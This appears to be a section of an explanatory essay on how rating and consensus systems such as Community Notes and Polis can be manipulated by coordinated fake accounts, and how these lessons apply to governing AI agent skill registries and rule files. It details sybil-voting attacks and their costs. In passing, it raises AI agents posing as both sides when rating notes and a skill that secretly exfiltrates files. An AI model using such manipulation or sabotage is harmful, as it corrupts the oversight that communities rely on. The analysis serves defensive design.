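Most of these safeguards make it harder to publish a bad note. Only two, the small margin for published notes and the search for coordinated accounts, do much to protect a good note from attack.

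### Posing as both sides

Because a rater's factor comes from past ratings, an attacker can create accounts that appear to disagree. For months, some accounts vote as one side would and others vote as the opposing side would. Then all of them approve the same note. Selvam's team, which includes four members of X's Community Notes staff, tested this in a simulation with 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes. A program predicted from each note's text how the two sides would receive it. The accounts' factors were spread from −0.4 to 0.4, enough to look like a politically mixed crowd.

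The team then calculated how many coordinated ratings it would take to lift real notes over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for 7.0% of the notes with below-median scores. The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes more extreme accounts than the simulation produced. Among all notes below the threshold, the share was 27.2%. No note with an intercept below −0.05 could be lifted with fewer than ten ratings, so the method works on mediocre notes but not on those that raters have clearly rejected.

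Ten ratings would cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for phone numbers. This estimate covers only the basic scoring model, not X's other safeguards. The attacker would also need accounts that are already six months old.

X has since added a check against this attack. It asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note, calculates a separate score from their ratings, and withholds the note if that score differs too much from the regular one. If the sample contained 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. That would raise the cost to around $3,000, which would deter a prankster, though a government could still afford it.

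This attack suits a patient insider, who can build the necessary voting record while doing useful work. Someone who hijacks accounts from both sides gets their voting records immediately.

### Why blocking takes fewer votes

Laprevotte simulated attacks on 10,000 published notes and 10,000 notes still awaiting a decision. The table shows how many a group of established accounts could flip if each account cast one vote.

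| Accounts | Published notes taken down | Pending notes published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

One account could take down almost a quarter of the published notes, while five could publish only 4% of the pending ones. This is probably because X publishes a note as soon as it qualifies, so many published notes are barely above the threshold. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the model, the median intercept of published notes was 0.416, close enough to the threshold that a hostile vote could push a note below it.

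These percentages are probably too high for X. The reconstruction approved only about 60% of the notes that X's main model had published, and it left out several safeguards. New ratings from honest users could also reverse an attack. But Selvam and colleagues separately found that a handful of hostile votes could bring many published notes below 0.40. X's random-sample check doesn't help against this, since it can withhold a note but can't restore one.

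Laprevotte proposes a rule under which a note also qualifies if its ratings are at least as strong as those of five earlier published notes on eight measures, and if it would still qualify after one more hostile vote. With this rule added to X's model, one account could take down 5.6% of notes instead of 24.4%, but five accounts could publish 17.7% of pending notes instead of 4.0%. A site has to decide which mistake is worse, and publishing a bad instruction for an AI agent to follow is usually worse than delaying a good one.

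Suppressing a whole category of notes takes far more accounts. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. When about 20% of the raters voted down every helpful note that leaned one way, none of those notes appeared, while notes leaning the other way were unaffected. If honest raters were polarized or chose notes by their politics, as few as 5% of raters voting this way could suppress nine-tenths of the targeted notes. X filters out raters who often disagree with the final decisions, but the filter failed once there were enough attackers to change those decisions.

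On the real site, 5% would be about 65,000 of the 1.3 million people who have rated notes. An attacker might need fewer, because about 20% of raters gave 80% of the ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026). The paper also found that the most active raters were more partisan than average. When the team reran the algorithm without some of these raters, different notes appeared. They concluded that whether a note appears often depends on a few dozen very active people.

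There is some evidence of organized voting on X itself. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers, whose owner had posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. A note correcting the claim appeared about three hours after someone proposed the note. The channel asked its subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and after about 24 hours the note lost its public status. CJR found at least 20 similar requests from this channel and one other.

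The timing suggests that the request worked but does not prove it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that ratings become more polarized after a note goes public, and that the data cannot distinguish organized manipulation from bias or ordinary partisan disagreement. A note can therefore lose its status without a campaign. If Telegram subscribers did cause this note to lose its status, they were probably real people voting from their own accounts, and an identity check would not have stopped them.

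### Notes written by AI

Since July 2025, X has let outsiders run AI programs that write notes. Human raters judge these notes like any others, so a program can propose a thousand notes without gaining any influence over which ones appear. This separation is worth copying in a skill registry, where agents could suggest improvements but not approve them.

AI-written notes compete for raters' attention. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed every other test in the reconstructed model but scored below 0.40. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Of the older notes in that third, 44% got no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. A large increase in new notes would probably worsen this shortage of ratings, and notes with few ratings are easier to manipulate.

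AI agents that rate notes would be a greater danger, since one person's agents could pose as both sides. According to Selvam and colleagues, no Community Notes product has a public interface that lets programs submit ratings. That slows such agents down, but a program that operates an ordinary web browser could still submit them.

### Principles written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used a form of bridging to write rules for an AI model. Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles. A model criticizes and revises its own answers according to these principles, then uses them to judge which of two answers is better. The experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, replaced the company's list with one from the public.

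Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how the organizers recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an open-source website, to vote "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

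The organizers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or impossible to carry out. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organizers kept the statements that both groups supported. They then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. The groups agreed on most subjects, but the organizers left out statements that divided them, such as those on whether an AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities.

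*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. These results show that a company can train a usable model on rules from the public. They are not evidence that the process resists manipulation, because nobody attacked it.

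An outsider would have had trouble attacking it, because the organizers chose who could take part. The organizers had more power than any participant, since they removed, merged and reworded statements. A dishonest organizer could have changed a rule after the vote. Publishing the original statements and votes next to the final list makes such a change easier to detect.

### What fake voters do to a Polis score

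Polis measures agreement across groups with a "group-aware consensus" score. It calculates one fraction for each group and multiplies the fractions together:

score = product over groups of (agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a group with very few votes from producing an extreme fraction. If 80 of 100 people in group A and 60 of 100 in group B agree with a statement, the score is (81/102) × (61/102), or 0.47. The table compares this score with the plain share of voters who agree.

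| Situation | Polis score | Plain share |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes only | 0.47 | 70% |
| 100 fake supporters join group A | 0.54 | 80% |
| 100 fake supporters join group B | 0.63 | 80% |
| 50 fake opponents form a new group | 0.01 | 56% |

Fake supporters raise the score more in group B, where support is lower. In group A, no number of them could raise it above 0.60, because group B's fraction would stay the same. To go higher, the attacker has to make some accounts vote like members of group B, as in the attack on Community Notes.

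The 50 fake opponents lower the score far more, because their group's fraction is 1/52 and the other groups' fractions are multiplied by it. This happens even though they make up only a fifth of the voters and a majority still agrees with the statement. If Polis had placed them in group B instead, the score would have fallen only to 0.32. An attacker therefore wants the fake accounts to form their own group. Polis groups people by their votes, so accounts that vote alike on many statements might do so.

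A site could require a group to reach a minimum size before its fraction counts. But a minimum high enough to exclude a group of 50 fake accounts would also take away the veto of a real minority of 50 people, whom the score is meant to protect.

### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI has also consulted the public, but without a bridging rule. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often over political, sexual and graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

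Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Fake participants could at most have created a misleading pattern in the rankings, which would have affected the Spec only if staff accepted a change based on it. This review also limited the public to an advisory role. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

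OpenAI still presents its collective alignment work as part of how it writes the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company is investing in.

### When a prompt library can use bridging

Bridging works only if people split along the same lines from one item to the next, and if enough of them have rated many of the same items to show which side each person is on. Political posts on X meet both conditions. A public set of principles for an AI model might too, because people have lasting disagreements over free speech or religion.

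Most prompt libraries don't have lasting opposed groups. People who use a skill for formatting spreadsheets may argue about one feature, but they don't split into the same two camps over the next skill. The software would still find some pattern in their ratings, perhaps a preference for short or long instructions, but agreement between people who differ on that would mean little. A rules file with five maintainers has too few raters for this calculation. Its maintainers could instead define the groups in advance, for example by requiring approval from one maintainer and one outside user.

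Even a suitable community should not rely on bridging to find hidden sabotage. If a skill works well but secretly copies files to an outside server, users on both sides may honestly rate it as helpful. Bridging is better suited to settling disputes over what a rule should say than to checking whether a file is safe.

Requiring agreement from both sides is safer for adding rules than for removing them. If an attacker blocks a new rule, agents keep following the old ones, which is often a tolerable delay. But if removing a line also required this agreement, a few accounts could keep a harmful instruction in place. A community can avoid this by requiring agreement from both sides only for additions and letting a trusted maintainer suspend a dangerous line immediately.

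### Choosing the voters at random

Fake accounts have an advantage in open votes because they always vote. Suppose a site has 10,000 eligible accounts, of which 100 are fake. If 200 honest users and all the fake accounts vote, the attacker has a third of the votes. If the site instead picks 200 accounts at random, on average only two will be fake.

That protection weakens if honest people ignore the invitation. With a 10% response rate, about 20 honest users would reply, and the two fakes would make up 9% of the voters instead of 1%. Paying people for their time, as survey companies do, helps keep the response rate up. Drawing names from an independent list of people is also safer than drawing them from a site's own accounts, since an attacker can create fake accounts.

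Unlike bridging, random sampling doesn't require two lasting camps, and it limits fake opponents as well as fake supporters. A hijacked account is also unlikely to be chosen. But a majority in the sample can still overrule a minority, so a deeply divided project may want to apply a bridging rule to the sample's votes, as Collective Constitutional AI did with its recruited participants. Sampling also gives power to whoever draws the sample and writes the questions, and a patient insider could seek that job.

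Random sampling is too slow and costly for every change to a skill, and most members of the public couldn't judge a script. It is better suited to occasional decisions about broad principles. For frequent decisions, it is more practical to combine open ratings for speed with a random sample as a check, as X does. On the published notes where sampled raters had given at least three ratings, Laprevotte found that about 91% of their verdicts were "helpful". So sampled raters usually like the notes selected by the open vote, and a large gap between the two results is a reason to investigate.
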